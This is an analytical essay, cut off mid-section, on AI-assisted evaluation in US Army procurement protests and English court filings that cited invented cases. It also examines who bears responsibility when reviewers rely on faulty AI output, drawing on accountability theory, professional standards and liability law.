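TRAX took the dispute to the Court of Federal Claims (case number 26-796). Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) dates the complaint to late July. The case number is low for that date, which suggests that TRAX first filed some weeks earlier and that the July document was a revised complaint.

In its complaint, TRAX now called the mistaken weakness "a classic AI hallucination" and said it contained invented references to TRAX's proposal that nobody on the board had checked. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026), the Army said the award authority had not used AI to evaluate the bids, but TRAX complained that the Army "refused to say" whether the board had.

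That gap mattered to TRAX because it thought the award authority had simply adopted the board's findings. If so, an AI error in the board's report could affect the award even if he never used the software himself. TRAX also argued that, with a $29.4 million premium at stake, removing even one weakness might have changed his decision.

The weakness by itself is poor evidence of AI use. An AI tool could have taken the word "mirroring" from one section and attached it to another, but human evaluators often make that kind of mistake too. The Quebec arbitrator's award was stronger evidence, because people seldom invent a court case and its citation.

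TRAX was right, though, that somebody had used AI on the bids. An Army analyst had to find out whether a platform called FAST TRACK could help with future competitions. The analyst tested it on the three real proposals and produced an evaluation of each, according to National Law Review. The Army maintained that the reports were not "useable" and had never entered the contract file.

The government first told the court that the board had looked at only one of the three reports. Further sworn statements showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer, the official who manages the purchase, and to two members of the evaluation board.

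### Why the AI reports belonged in the record

The Army argued that it had not used the reports to make its decision, so they did not belong in the record. The court disagreed, because the record has to contain what officials considered, even if they did not rely on it.

The reports plainly concerned the decision, because FAST TRACK had produced them to assess the merits of these particular bids, not just to demonstrate the software. They also seem to have existed during the evaluation. The court thought it unlikely that the analyst had generated them only after the board finished, as the government said, because the board's final evaluation of the third bidder closely resembled the AI's.

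The whole board had also met to look at the report on the third bidder. For the other two, the court found it enough that the contracting officer and two board members had received copies. In a passage quoted by National Law Review, the court said that whether the board found the output useful "has no bearing on whether it was considered".

If an evaluator could keep an AI report out of the record by denying its influence, the agency would be choosing the evidence in its own case, and nobody could test the denial. Officials nearly always believe that they made up their own minds, so an evaluator whom the report had swayed might sincerely deny it. The experiments on over-reliance give a judge good reason to want to see the report itself.

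Under this distinction, an agency can avoid the problem by keeping AI reports away from everyone who works on the live competition, which would be a sensible way to run a test. But an evaluator can also avoid it by pasting a bid into a chatbot, reading the answer and closing the window. National Law Review cautions that the ruling does not require agencies to preserve every AI analysis. The Army's reports came to light partly because the analyst was running an official test and had sent them to colleagues, so informal use would be much harder to find.

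### "More is needed"

Once the reports were in the record, the parties could compare them with the board's evaluation. Several passages about the third bidder matched the AI's text almost sentence for sentence. That is strong evidence that one text came from the other, although both could have borrowed some wording from the bid.

This did not help TRAX much, because the matching passages were not about TRAX. There was little overlap in the evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range. TRAX also could not identify an error in the findings it challenged and trace it to the AI. The court held that "more is needed" to prove improper reliance, according to another National Law Review article, and rejected the protest. It released the public version of its opinion on 22 September 2026.

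TRAX asked the judge to defer less to the board's findings because AI might have written them, even without proof that AI had caused a particular mistake. That request is reasonable in principle. Judges defer to evaluators because they are experts who have read the bids, and there is less reason to defer to a paragraph that an expert has copied from a program. The court refused because TRAX had not shown how any use of AI undermined the findings.

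The court's position is easiest to defend where a finding can be checked against the bid. Southwest Range either promised to keep the whole workforce or it didn't, regardless of whether software noticed the promise first. Without some limit of this kind, a losing bidder could overturn a $449 million contract because an analyst had tried out a new tool, and the winner would suffer for a mistake it didn't make.

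The position is harder to defend when the finding is a judgement. The board praised Southwest Range for its "minimal and streamlined layers of management". GAO could confirm that the organisation chart fitted this description, but no document can show whether the structure deserved a significant strength or an ordinary one. If an evaluator had read an AI report that called the structure excellent, the report might have led to a higher rating even if the evaluator copied none of its sentences.

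Comparing the texts therefore detects copying but not anchoring, where an evaluator adopts the AI's conclusion and writes it up in fresh words. Writing it up means thinking about it, so this evaluator has probably done more work than one who pastes the AI's paragraph, but may be no more independent. A comparison also would not reveal a good feature of TRAX's bid that the AI had missed and the evaluators then overlooked.

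Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, raises a broader concern in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The legal standard for reviewing federal decisions presupposes a person who deliberates, understands the basis for the decision and can explain it. An agency could formally meet this standard with a fluent explanation that no official could defend under questioning. Evaluators rarely testify in these cases, so officials are unlikely to face such questioning.

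### The government's changing account

On 5 October 2026 the court ordered the government to provide more information about its sworn statements. Three days later Lyskawa (2026), in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions*, reported that a judge of the same court had told four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions. The judge was concerned about factual misrepresentations of the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals. The article almost certainly describes the same dispute. No report of the outcome or of an appeal by TRAX had appeared by early December.

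Sanctions against the attorneys would not by themselves give TRAX the contract. But they would matter to later bidders, who have no independent way to find out what officials did with AI and depend on the agency to look for the reports and describe them accurately. The attorneys in turn depend on what the analyst, the contracting officer and the board members tell them, and each of these people may know only part of what happened. A false statement can come from poor internal communication as easily as from intent to hide something.

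### What a losing bidder can prove

To win by arguing that AI distorted an award, a bidder has to establish who wrote the finding, which officials saw the AI's version, and that the finding affected the result. TRAX got a good answer only on which officials saw the AI's version. Nobody established who or what wrote the mistaken weakness, and GAO had already decided that it did not matter.

Other bidders have won in the same court without mentioning AI, by attacking weaknesses visible in the record. In January 2026 the court blocked an Army order after the company Eleit challenged the technical evaluation. Perry (2026), in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*, explains that the Army had not connected the content of either proposal to the rating it received. Eleit didn't have to prove why the explanation was missing.

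General Dynamics won part of its case over a contract awarded by the US agency that runs Medicare. The court found that officials had used wrong and inconsistent figures for the labour hours a rival had offered, according to LAW.co's *General Dynamics Information Technology, Inc. v. United States* (2026). The court gave the agency 45 days to redo that part of the evaluation with the correct numbers and make a new decision. It rejected the company's other arguments.

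| Challenge | What the bidder could show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TRAX at GAO | A mistaken weakness, which the Army admitted | Denied, because the award authority had not relied on it |
| TRAX in court | Officials had received AI reports on the live bids | Reports added to the record, protest rejected |
| Eleit | Ratings with no explanation | Order blocked |
| General Dynamics | Wrong labour-hour figures | Evaluation sent back |
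| Military scrap sale | An irrational evaluation | Denied, because there was no prejudice |

The table suggests that a bidder's suspicion of AI use is most useful as a reason to look for ordinary errors. If the software misread a price or a staffing table, the bidder can win on that mistake, whoever made it. The bidder can also win if the board copied AI text that does not explain the rating. An AI report that is merely in the record adds little to either argument, though it may show a bidder where to look.

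The results also give award authorities conflicting incentives. GAO's reasoning in TRAX protects an award when the explanation leaves out a doubtful finding, but Eleit won because the agency explained too little. AI makes it easy to satisfy both by generating pages of plausible reasons for every strength. A judge who reviews only the written record would find it hard to tell those reasons from an evaluator's own.

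In an earlier protest, Salient CRGT, a technology contractor, alleged that a Defense Department agency had let AI do evaluation work that its employees should have done. GAO dismissed the allegation as abandoned on 5 January 2026, as it does when a protester does not respond to the agency's answer to an argument. GAO therefore did not decide how much of an evaluation an agency may leave to AI.

### The American rules

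No federal purchasing rule deals specifically with AI in the evaluation of bids. The most relevant provision is section 15.308 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which requires the award authority to exercise independent judgement. It was written when an award authority's reports came from colleagues and consultants. An award authority who carefully weighs the evaluation board's report complies with the rule, even if some of the board's findings came from software.

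The award authority's independent judgement is a weak safeguard against AI errors in the evaluation. The White Sands award authority could assess whether five significant strengths justified a 7% premium, but he was unlikely to discover that one of the findings did not match the bid unless he read the bid himself. The evaluators are best placed to catch such errors, but section 15.308 does not cover them.

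The lack of a specific rule makes it harder for a bidder to show that an agency broke the law, but the agency's decision must still meet the ordinary requirement of being reasonable. Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network before the TRAX ruling, thought agencies would now have to prove that a human had meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. The court did not require that proof and left the bidder to show what the AI had done wrong.

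General White House rules on AI could fill some of the gap. The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets requirements for agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the staff who operate them, make sure a human can intervene, and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate.

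It isn't clear that a tool for evaluating bids qualifies as high-impact. A company that loses a contract suffers a serious commercial loss, but it is debatable whether that loss is an effect on its rights. An agency can also argue that its evaluators make the decision and that the AI report is not a "principal basis" for it. Because "principal basis" is a test of reliance, a report that officials considered but did not rely on could belong in the record without triggering any of the high-impact duties.

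David Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors, says that few civilian agencies report their use of AI in bid evaluation as high-impact. According to Defense One, he told reporters that these agencies have either not adopted the minimum safeguards or not disclosed them. He expects this to make it harder for bidders to prove their allegations. With a published inventory, a bidder would at least know which tool to ask about.

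The Defense Department has disclosed its use of AI in some competitions. In one request for proposals, it told bidders that it might use AI to summarise their bids, check compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses or risks, according to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*. It said government staff would make all the final judgements.

That notice is better than none, but it would have revealed little about White Sands. The dispute there was over what two board members and a contracting officer did with particular reports, which a general warning at the start of a competition cannot show. A list of strengths and weaknesses is also what an evaluation board is supposed to produce. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) includes finding compliance gaps and summarising technical approaches among the potential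 benefits of AI, but warns that choosing a contractor involves more than processing documents.

Agencies have a reason to want AI's help. An adviser at the Department of Transportation told a conference that a request that used to attract about ten responses now attracts 500, because companies use chatbots to write them. If the alternative to AI is a hurried reading by tired staff, a ban might not improve decisions.

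Alan Chvotkin, another lawyer who advises contractors, wants agencies to announce in advance whether and where they will use AI. He distinguishes checking compliance from evaluating proposals. Bidders could then decide whether to ask about the AI at their debriefing, the meeting or letter in which the agency explains why they lost. National Law Review suggests that they ask whether the agency generated AI reports on their bid, when, and who received them. An agency can refuse to answer, but a vague or shifting reply would give the bidder a reason to ask a court to complete the record.

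The government is rewriting the regulation. On 18 September 2026, four days before the TRAX opinion became public, it proposed new text for 16 parts, including Part 15, which governs competitions like the one at White Sands. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives 19 October as the deadline for public comment. The changes could reword or renumber the rule on independent judgement.

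Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (27 October 2026) reported calls for the council that writes the regulation to set standards for AI in purchasing. The most useful standard would be a modest requirement that agencies keep every AI output an evaluator receives about a live bid, with the date and the recipients' names. The questions that took months to resolve in TRAX would then take an afternoon. The requirement would add little work for officials who use an approved tool, because the software could save the files automatically, but it would not address officials' use of their own tools.

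### The UK and the rest of Europe

British bidders start with more information about their scores. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a buyer must send each bidder whose tender it assessed a summary that explains the marks and compares them with the winner's. The buyer must then normally wait at least eight working days before signing the contract. A bidder who sues within that period and notifies the buyer automatically stops the signing until a court decides otherwise.

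Buyers do not have to disclose in the summary whether AI proposed the marks, and the UK's policy note on AI in purchasing does little to fill that gap. The Act requires buyers to keep the records they consider sufficient to explain their material decisions. A buyer could decide, as the Army did, that it need not keep a discarded AI report because the report does not help explain its decision.

A losing bidder who sued in England could probably obtain such a report more easily than one in the US, if the buyer still had it. English disclosure rules generally require each side to hand over relevant documents that damage its own case, so the argument about consideration and reliance would matter less. Evaluators also give evidence at trial, so a barrister could ask one why her comments matched the software's and what she had read before choosing the mark. In the Court of Federal Claims, TRAX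 could only compare documents.

English courts are also reluctant to second-guess evaluators, and intervene over a score only if it contains a manifest error. But British buyers normally use numerical marks, so a judge can correct the marks and recalculate the result. In 2016 the High Court found that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority had made manifest errors in a competition to dismantle old nuclear sites, which one group had won by about one percentage point. The judge corrected the marks and concluded that the losing group should have won. The calculation would have been the same if an AI tool had caused the errors.

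The Italian Council of State's ruling on a bidder that used ChatGPT suggests that courts elsewhere will also focus on the substance of a score. A bidder who complained about the buyer's AI would probably have to prove specific errors too. In EU countries, the AI Act gives such a bidder little help because its high-risk list leaves out tender evaluation.

The same Italian court has been stricter about software that makes the decision itself. In 2019 it heard complaints from teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to schools, in some cases far from home. It held that a public body must be able to explain how its algorithm works, and that a human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. In a tender, these rules would mainly put an award at risk if the buyer could not explain an AI's marks or had no real way to change them. An award by a buyer like the Army, whose evaluators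 had formally written the findings themselves, would be at less risk.

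## Who is responsible when the reviewer relied on the AI and it was wrong?

A court that reviews an award or ruling decides whether it stands, but rarely decides who should answer for the mistake. Institutions mostly hold whoever signs the decision responsible. English judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name, and the human arbitrator is responsible for an award that the American Arbitration Association's software drafted. This rule avoids arguments about what the software did and gives the person who signs a strong reason to check the decision.

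### Two cases that did not exist

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, also represents foreign authorities seeking extradition. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, which the High Court decided in July 2026, it opposed the appeals of two people whom Romania wanted back to serve prison terms of four and five months. The main legal issue was whether judges should still follow an older ruling on short sentences that a foreign court has combined into one. The CPS cited two High Court decisions that did not exist as evidence that judges had kept following it.

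The CPS told the court that the citations had probably come from AI. But it named human error as the "operative cause", because the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document before filing it. Managers checked 78 other cases the lawyer had handled and found no similar problem. Mr Justice Sweeting accepted the apology. The error was found before the hearing and did not affect the result.

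This explanation is correct but incomplete. There would probably have been no false citations without the AI, and they would not have reached the court if the lawyer had checked them, so both were causes. Choosing one as the "operative" cause is a judgement about who should have acted. That judgement is easy here, because looking up a case takes about a minute and lawyers had a duty to do it long before AI.

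Others besides the lawyer could have checked the citations. The CPS's document was dated 3 June 2025, and a junior barrister repeated the citations in another dated 12 June. Between those dates the High Court issued its ruling in *Ayinde*, a widely reported warning to lawyers about citing invented cases. The court that considered whether to let the appeals proceed also missed the error. In February 2026 the barristers filed a new written argument that dropped both cases without saying why, and the other side raised the matter by email the next day.

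The CPS then gave the court a wrong account of who had noticed the error. Its letter of March 2026 said that its barristers had missed it until the other side pointed it out, and that the CPS would raise this with them. In fact, the junior barrister had also been unable to find the cases and had alerted the CPS shortly before the other side did. The CPS corrected its account in June, after the judge had circulated a draft judgment that repeated the wrong one. It took four months to establish who had known what, even though the error was unusually simple and anyone could look up the two citations.

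The judgment does not record which AI tool the lawyer used, whether the CPS had provided it, or how much time the lawyer had. Rowe's *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* reports that the service does not use AI in legal decisions or when deciding whether to charge someone, which does not rule out using it for drafting. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports no sign that the judge had applied the *Ayinde* guidance on whether to take further action. Taking responsibility therefore meant an apology and an internal review, whereas one of the judges in *FJL v TGO* decided to refer the acting judge to a professional regulator.

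### Four harder tests

Four invented situations show how far the rule about signing can go.

*The false citation.* An arbitrator signs an AI-drafted award whose main legal point rests on a case that does not exist.

In the hospital dispute, the AI summary leaves out a site diary showing that the owner kept the contractor off the roof for three weeks. The judge checks every statement in the summary against its source, finds them all accurate and rules for the owner.

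A city gives an evaluator ten minutes to confirm the AI's score for each 300-page bid for a waste contract. The evaluator confirms a score that ignores the annex on public holidays.

The supplier of the scoring tool replaces the underlying model overnight. The old model scored Bid A on Tuesday, and the new one scores Bid B on Wednesday. The new model gives service plans 1.5 points more on average, which raises Bid B's total from 6.8 to 7.55, above Bid A's 7.3.

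| | Who knew | Who could have prevented it | Who had authority | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False citation | Nobody, but a search would have told the arbitrator | The arbitrator, in a minute | The arbitrator | The arbitrator, who saved time |
| Missing diary | The contractor, if anyone had shown it the summary | The judge, by reading everything; the court, by testing the tool | The judge, and the court that supplied the tool | The court, which cleared the case sooner, and the owner |
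| Ten-minute review | The managers and the evaluator | The managers, by allowing more time | The managers | The city, which saved staff costs, and Bid B |
| Changed model | The supplier | The supplier, by giving notice; the city, by insisting on it | The supplier over the model, the city over the contract | The supplier, which maintains one version, and Bid B |

The rule works well for the false citation, where one person had both the ability and the authority to prevent the error and gained from skipping the check.

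Blaming the judge works badly in the case of the missing diary. The judge did everything that a source-checking procedure requires, and could have been certain of finding the diary only by reading 9,000 pages. Blaming the judge therefore amounts to banning reliance on summaries. If a court system wants that ban, it should announce it and give judges time to read the documents, instead of supplying a summary tool and blaming whoever uses it.

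An evaluator who has ten minutes to review 300 pages has two seconds a page. The managers who set that limit knew roughly how much checking it allowed. The evaluator also knew, and bears some responsibility for confirming a score that nobody could have checked properly in the time. An evaluator who writes "checked the summary only" on the form has done most of what a junior official can do, and the award authority then knows how far to rely on the score.

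When the model changes partway through scoring, the harm comes from mixing scores from two versions, even though each version might rank the bids correctly if it scored all of them. An evaluator who sees a 7.5 for Bid B's service plan has no way to tell that the same plan would have received a 6 the day before.

Benefiting from an arrangement is a reason to make someone pay for the harm it causes, though it doesn't make them guilty. If a city keeps the savings from a quick review, it seems unfair for a losing bidder to bear the cost of the resulting mistakes.

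### Many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the underlying difficulty long before these tools existed. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. This is known as the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together. Thompson (1980) rejects both responses and asks whether each person helped to cause the result and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

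This works better than it might seem to, provided the questions are specific. No one person may have caused the wrong firm to win, but a particular manager did set a ten-minute limit. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) also allows only a narrow excuse of ignorance. Managers can be responsible without having foreseen which evaluator would miss which annex, because any competent manager knows that rushed people miss things.

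The method still cannot always account for all the harm, because a few small lapses can misdirect a ten-year contract and cause more harm than the individual faults add up to. Thompson proposes appointing named people who must monitor how the organisation works and correct its defects. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame for the next failure, even when it has many causes. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for refusing to judge individuals, because its report then gave little guidance about which jobs to redesign.

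Thompson acknowledges the irony that appointing an overseer adds still more people to the process. The larger risk is that the overseer has no budget and no power to stop a purchase, which gives the institution someone to blame without making failure less likely.

### The responsibility gap

Thompson assumes that the contributors are people. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create a different problem. Normally a machine's operator answers for what it does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers when it does not. Both responsibilities depend on control, because people can fairly be held responsible only for what they could predict and influence. If a machine changes its own behaviour after delivery, neither the operator nor the manufacturer controls it. In one example, a lift learns traffic patterns and one day leaves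 an executive stranded for half an hour. The programmer wrote a good learning method and the owner used the lift properly, so nobody seems to be responsible.

A human expert could verify every output and take responsibility for it, which Matthias calls "the trivial solution" in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. But that software was meant for places without an expert, and if an expert were available for every machine, the machines would be unnecessary.

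Courts and purchasing offices have adopted this trivial solution as their main safeguard, so the objection matters to them. The objection is too strong as a general claim, because a fact that is slow to find can be quick to confirm. But it holds for omissions, because checking whether the AI left something out means rereading the record.

The other half of the argument fits today's tools less well. The language models in these products generally do not learn from each case. Their behaviour changes when a company decides to release a new version or alter the instructions, so an identifiable firm knew of the change and could have told its customers. Matthias's point still applies only in that even the supplier cannot predict which page a model will overlook.

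### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crushes to absorb an impact. That part protects the driver, whereas an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the people who built and managed it.

The main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge of the reactor's water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error and gave much less attention to the design of the control room, or to managers who had put up with a filter that kept clogging.

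The ten-minute review fits this description closely, since the evaluator's name is on a score that other people made impossible to check. The false citation does not fit, because the arbitrator had complete control over whether to look up the case. Most real events fit it only partly. One example, which Elish also discusses, is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture but also found that the driver had been looking at a phone.

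Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents, which shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The comparison also fits judges and arbitrators less well, because they rarely face consequences for their mistakes and the losing party bears the harm.

### Tracking and tracing

A philosophical account of "meaningful human control", written mainly about autonomous weapons, offers a more precise test with two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

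Tracking means that the people and software together respond to the reasons that ought to matter, so that if the relevant facts had been different, the result would have been different too. Researchers found that an image classifier that did well at telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background rather than on the animals. Similarly, a scoring tool that rewards polished prose could perform well on past tenders and fail on the next one.

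A city can test for this by deleting the public-holiday exclusion from a copy of Bid B and scoring the bid again. If the mark stays the same, it doesn't reflect something the city cares about, and an evaluator who approves the mark in ten minutes won't correct for that.

Tracing means that at least one person involved understands both what the system can and cannot do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the tool often skips annexes but assume that the city's evaluators will catch this. The evaluators know that they are responsible but think the tool reads everything. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but nobody is in control because no one person has all of it.

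A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still responsible for having driven. Similarly, if nobody could spot an error under a given review process, the official may be responsible for having agreed to that process, or the manager for having designed it.

A decision can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A corrupt official who knows that a tool favours a friend's company, and uses it for that reason, is in control and fully to blame. The test also leaves open whose reasons count. Published criteria largely settle that in a tender, but the parties to a contested case often disagree about it.

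### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes them from those who accept that gaps exist but see little to worry about and from those who do worry. The sceptics argue that an AI output affects nobody until a person chooses to rely on it. If the choice was careless, that person is to blame. If it was reasonable, the harm was an accident, like a doctor's wrong diagnosis after a normally reliable laboratory test, and no blame is missing. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that harm caused by AI leaves an abundance of responsible people.

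This is convincing about the false citation and mostly convincing about the ten-minute review. It also explains why the judge who missed the diary may be blameless.

The comparison with an accident fails when a tool is used at scale. Suppose a court uses a summary tool on 30,000 files a year and the tool drops a decisive page in one file out of a thousand. Each judge may be reasonable to rely on it, since the chance of harm in any one case is tiny. But the court can expect about 30 wrongly decided cases a year, and whoever approved the tool is responsible for them, because approving it meant accepting that number, knowingly or not.

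Each participant can also reasonably rely on another. The supplier relies on the human check, the judge on the court's testing, and the court on the supplier's accuracy figures. The sceptics are right that someone can examine each of these choices, but doing so usually shows that several people asked too few questions, which is the problem Thompson describes.

A different reply is that some responsibility gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) starts from the idea that morality is often tragic, meaning that every available option does some wrong. Letting a machine choose could spare people the blame, which might appeal to a family judge with two bad options. But this is hard to accept on behalf of the parent who loses, because the state will enforce the order and, as Meliniotis argues, owes the loser someone who will answer for it.

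Besides someone to blame, an injured party may want an explanation, a public body that answers openly for what happened, or a person whose job is to stop it happening again, and any of these can also be lacking. The missing diary may leave nobody to blame, but the court could still provide the other three.

### Negligence and the professional standard

An injured party usually wants money, and the ordinary way to seek it is a claim in negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused the loss. In England, a professional generally meets the standard by acting as a responsible body of colleagues would, provided that their view is logically defensible. When the professional relied on AI, the test is whether responsible colleagues would have relied on the same output after the same amount of checking. Almost nobody would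 defend leaving a citation unchecked. Opinion is divided on relying on a summary that is accurate but incomplete, and it will shift as the tools improve.

The standard could eventually also make people liable for not using AI. According to Sinclair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted in 2025 that lawyers would face claims for failing to use AI where they should have.

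A bigger obstacle is that negligence law seldom compensates a purely financial loss unless the defendant took on a responsibility towards the claimant. The contractor in the hospital dispute can sue its own lawyer for missing the diary, but generally not the owner's lawyer, who owed it no duty of care.

Surveyors, who include many construction adjudicators and valuation experts, have the most detailed rules so far on how to rely on AI carefully. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), a mandatory standard from their professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), took effect on 9 March 2026. It covers AI output with a "material impact" on a surveying service, such as a summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report.

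For such output, the surveyor must write down a decision about its reliability, listing the assumptions, each area of concern and the reason for it, whether anything could reduce the concern, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise this document and accept responsibility for using the output. In a 2026 article, RICS says the AI system cannot take responsibility for the result.

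The standard also requires firms to keep a register of the AI systems they use, update a list of the risks at least every quarter and train staff every year. Before buying a tool, they must ask the supplier in writing about the tool's training data and the extent of the supplier's liability, and record the risk if the supplier won't answer. They must tell clients in advance when they will use AI, and how to contest its use or seek redress.

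Most rules leave open who is accountable for AI output that nobody reviewed, but one provision settles it. When a firm produces large volumes of AI output, its surveyors can check random samples instead of every item, but the firm, which earned the fee, remains accountable for each item whether or not anyone checked it. If a firm checks 50 valuations out of 1,000, it still answers to a client whose valuation was wrong and outside the sample.

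The standard would not have caught every problem in the four situations. Deciding whether a summary is reliable does not require anyone to search the record for omissions. The register has to show when the firm first used a system and when it will next review it, but not which version produced a given output, so an overnight change could go unnoticed. The standard also does not mention construction adjudication, and a surveyor who sits as an adjudicator could argue that adjudicating is not a surveying service.

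RICS will take its AI standard into account in disciplinary cases and thinks judges are likely to do so in court. *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, points out that the standard matters to insurers who cover surveyors against negligence claims. A written reliability decision can protect a surveyor, but if it is missing or lacks detail, the client's lawyer can easily use that against them.

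### When the decision-maker is immune

These claims mostly fail against the people who decide disputes. In England the position depends on which kind of decision-maker the parties had.

| Decision-maker | Can the loser sue over a careless mistake? | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | No | Appeal, complaint, discipline |
| Arbitrator | No, unless the arbitrator acted in bad faith | A court may set the award aside |
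| Construction adjudicator | No, unless the adjudicator acted in bad faith | A court may refuse to enforce the decision, and the adjudicator may lose the fee |
| Expert determiner | Usually yes, unless the contract excludes it | The contract may allow a fresh determination |

In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that the parties did not have to pay an adjudicator for a decision that was unenforceable because the process had been unfair. Adjudicators can try to protect their fees against this in their terms of appointment. An adjudicator who lets software do the reading may be more likely to lose the fee than to be sued.

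Ordinary carelessness is not bad faith. An arbitrator who knowingly signed an unread draft and presented it as their own work might come close, but this has to be argued case by case. Immunity is usually justified as a way to protect independent judgement. That justification is weaker when nobody exercised any judgement, but removing immunity would encourage disappointed parties to allege that a machine wrote the award.

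Immunity may not extend to everyone around the arbitrator. England's Arbitration Act 1996 protects an arbitrator's employees and agents, and it protects an institution from liability for appointing an arbitrator and for what that arbitrator does. Supplying software that drafts the award is a separate activity, and it is unclear whether the Act would cover a fault in that software.

Public buyers have no such immunity. In the dispute over old nuclear sites, a judge corrected the marks and found that the wrong group had won, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority paid the losing companies nearly £100 million in 2017 to settle. Taxpayers, not the evaluators, bore that cost. In the US Court of Federal Claims, a bidder can normally recover only what it spent preparing its bid, so even a company that proved it lost a contract because of an AI error would not recover its lost profit.

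### What the supplier owes

Meliniotis regards developer responsibility as a legal fiction, because a company's name on a product is not a person's judgement. But the law routinely holds companies responsible, and they can pay damages.

The supplier's contract is with the city or the court, not with the losing party. Standard terms for business software commonly disclaim accuracy, leave the customer to verify the output, and cap liability at roughly a year's fees. If a city pays £40,000 a year for a scoring tool and owes a losing bidder £2 million because the supplier changed the model, such a cap would let the city recover at most 2% of its loss. English courts can strike down an unreasonable cap in standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so between businesses that could have negotiated.

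Europe's new Product Liability Directive appears to offer an answer. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI, without proof of carelessness, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by its own update. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

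The directive also contains a rule that works against the moral crumple zone. A manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when somebody else's act or omission contributed to the harm, so a supplier could not reduce a claim by arguing that an official should have caught the error.

The directive does not help most people who lose because of a bad AI-assisted decision. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, or the loss of non-professional data. The losing bidder in the waste tender cannot claim, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial, even though the directive's rule on updates fits its situation well. An asylum seeker who developed a diagnosed illness after a wrongful refusal might have a claim, but would have to prove that a defect in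 the software caused the refusal and the illness.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI under national law, but abandoned it in 2025. Claims for financial loss therefore depend on each country's ordinary rules.

### Ways to share the responsibility

Most proposals would keep the person who signs and make others answer for the parts that this person cannot control.

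| Proposal | Helps most with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the institution | Ten-minute review, missing diary | The institution's own budget pays, which in public bodies means taxpayers |
| A named owner for each step | Ten-minute review, changed model | An owner without power is just another person to blame |
| Logs | False citation, changed model | They record an error but neither prevent nor pay for it |
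| Insurance | Missing diary | Nobody claims for an error they never discover |
| Supplier warranties | Changed model | Small buyers have little bargaining power |

A duty on the institution would start with the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt a tool. A workable way to divide responsibility is by the review procedure. The reviewer answers for skipping it or ignoring an obvious warning sign, and the institution answers for errors that a person following it would miss. The judge who checked every source would then not be responsible, and the court would answer for the missing diary. The drawback is that reviewers may do only what the procedure requires, so they should still have to act on visible doubts.

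Naming an owner for each part of a decision applies Thompson's remedy to ordinary work. In the waste tender, the head of purchasing would answer for choosing the tool, a contract manager for the version in use, the panel chair for the time allowed per bid, each evaluator for the scores, and the award authority for the final reasons. RICS already requires firms to set out the roles and liabilities of everyone who buys or uses AI. The arrangement works only if each owner can refuse. For example, a panel chair who answers for the time allowed must be able to postpone the award.

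A log makes the other proposals enforceable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes "decision–action lineage", a record that runs from the source data through retrieval, recommendation and decision to the effect, with an entry each time one software agent hands work to another. The CPS would have benefited from a similar record of handovers between people, because an entry for the day the junior barrister reported the missing cases would have made its second apology unnecessary.

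Insurance gives up the search for blame and spreads the cost. Ignoring administration, the price per decision is:

premium = share of decisions with a harmful error × average loss per error

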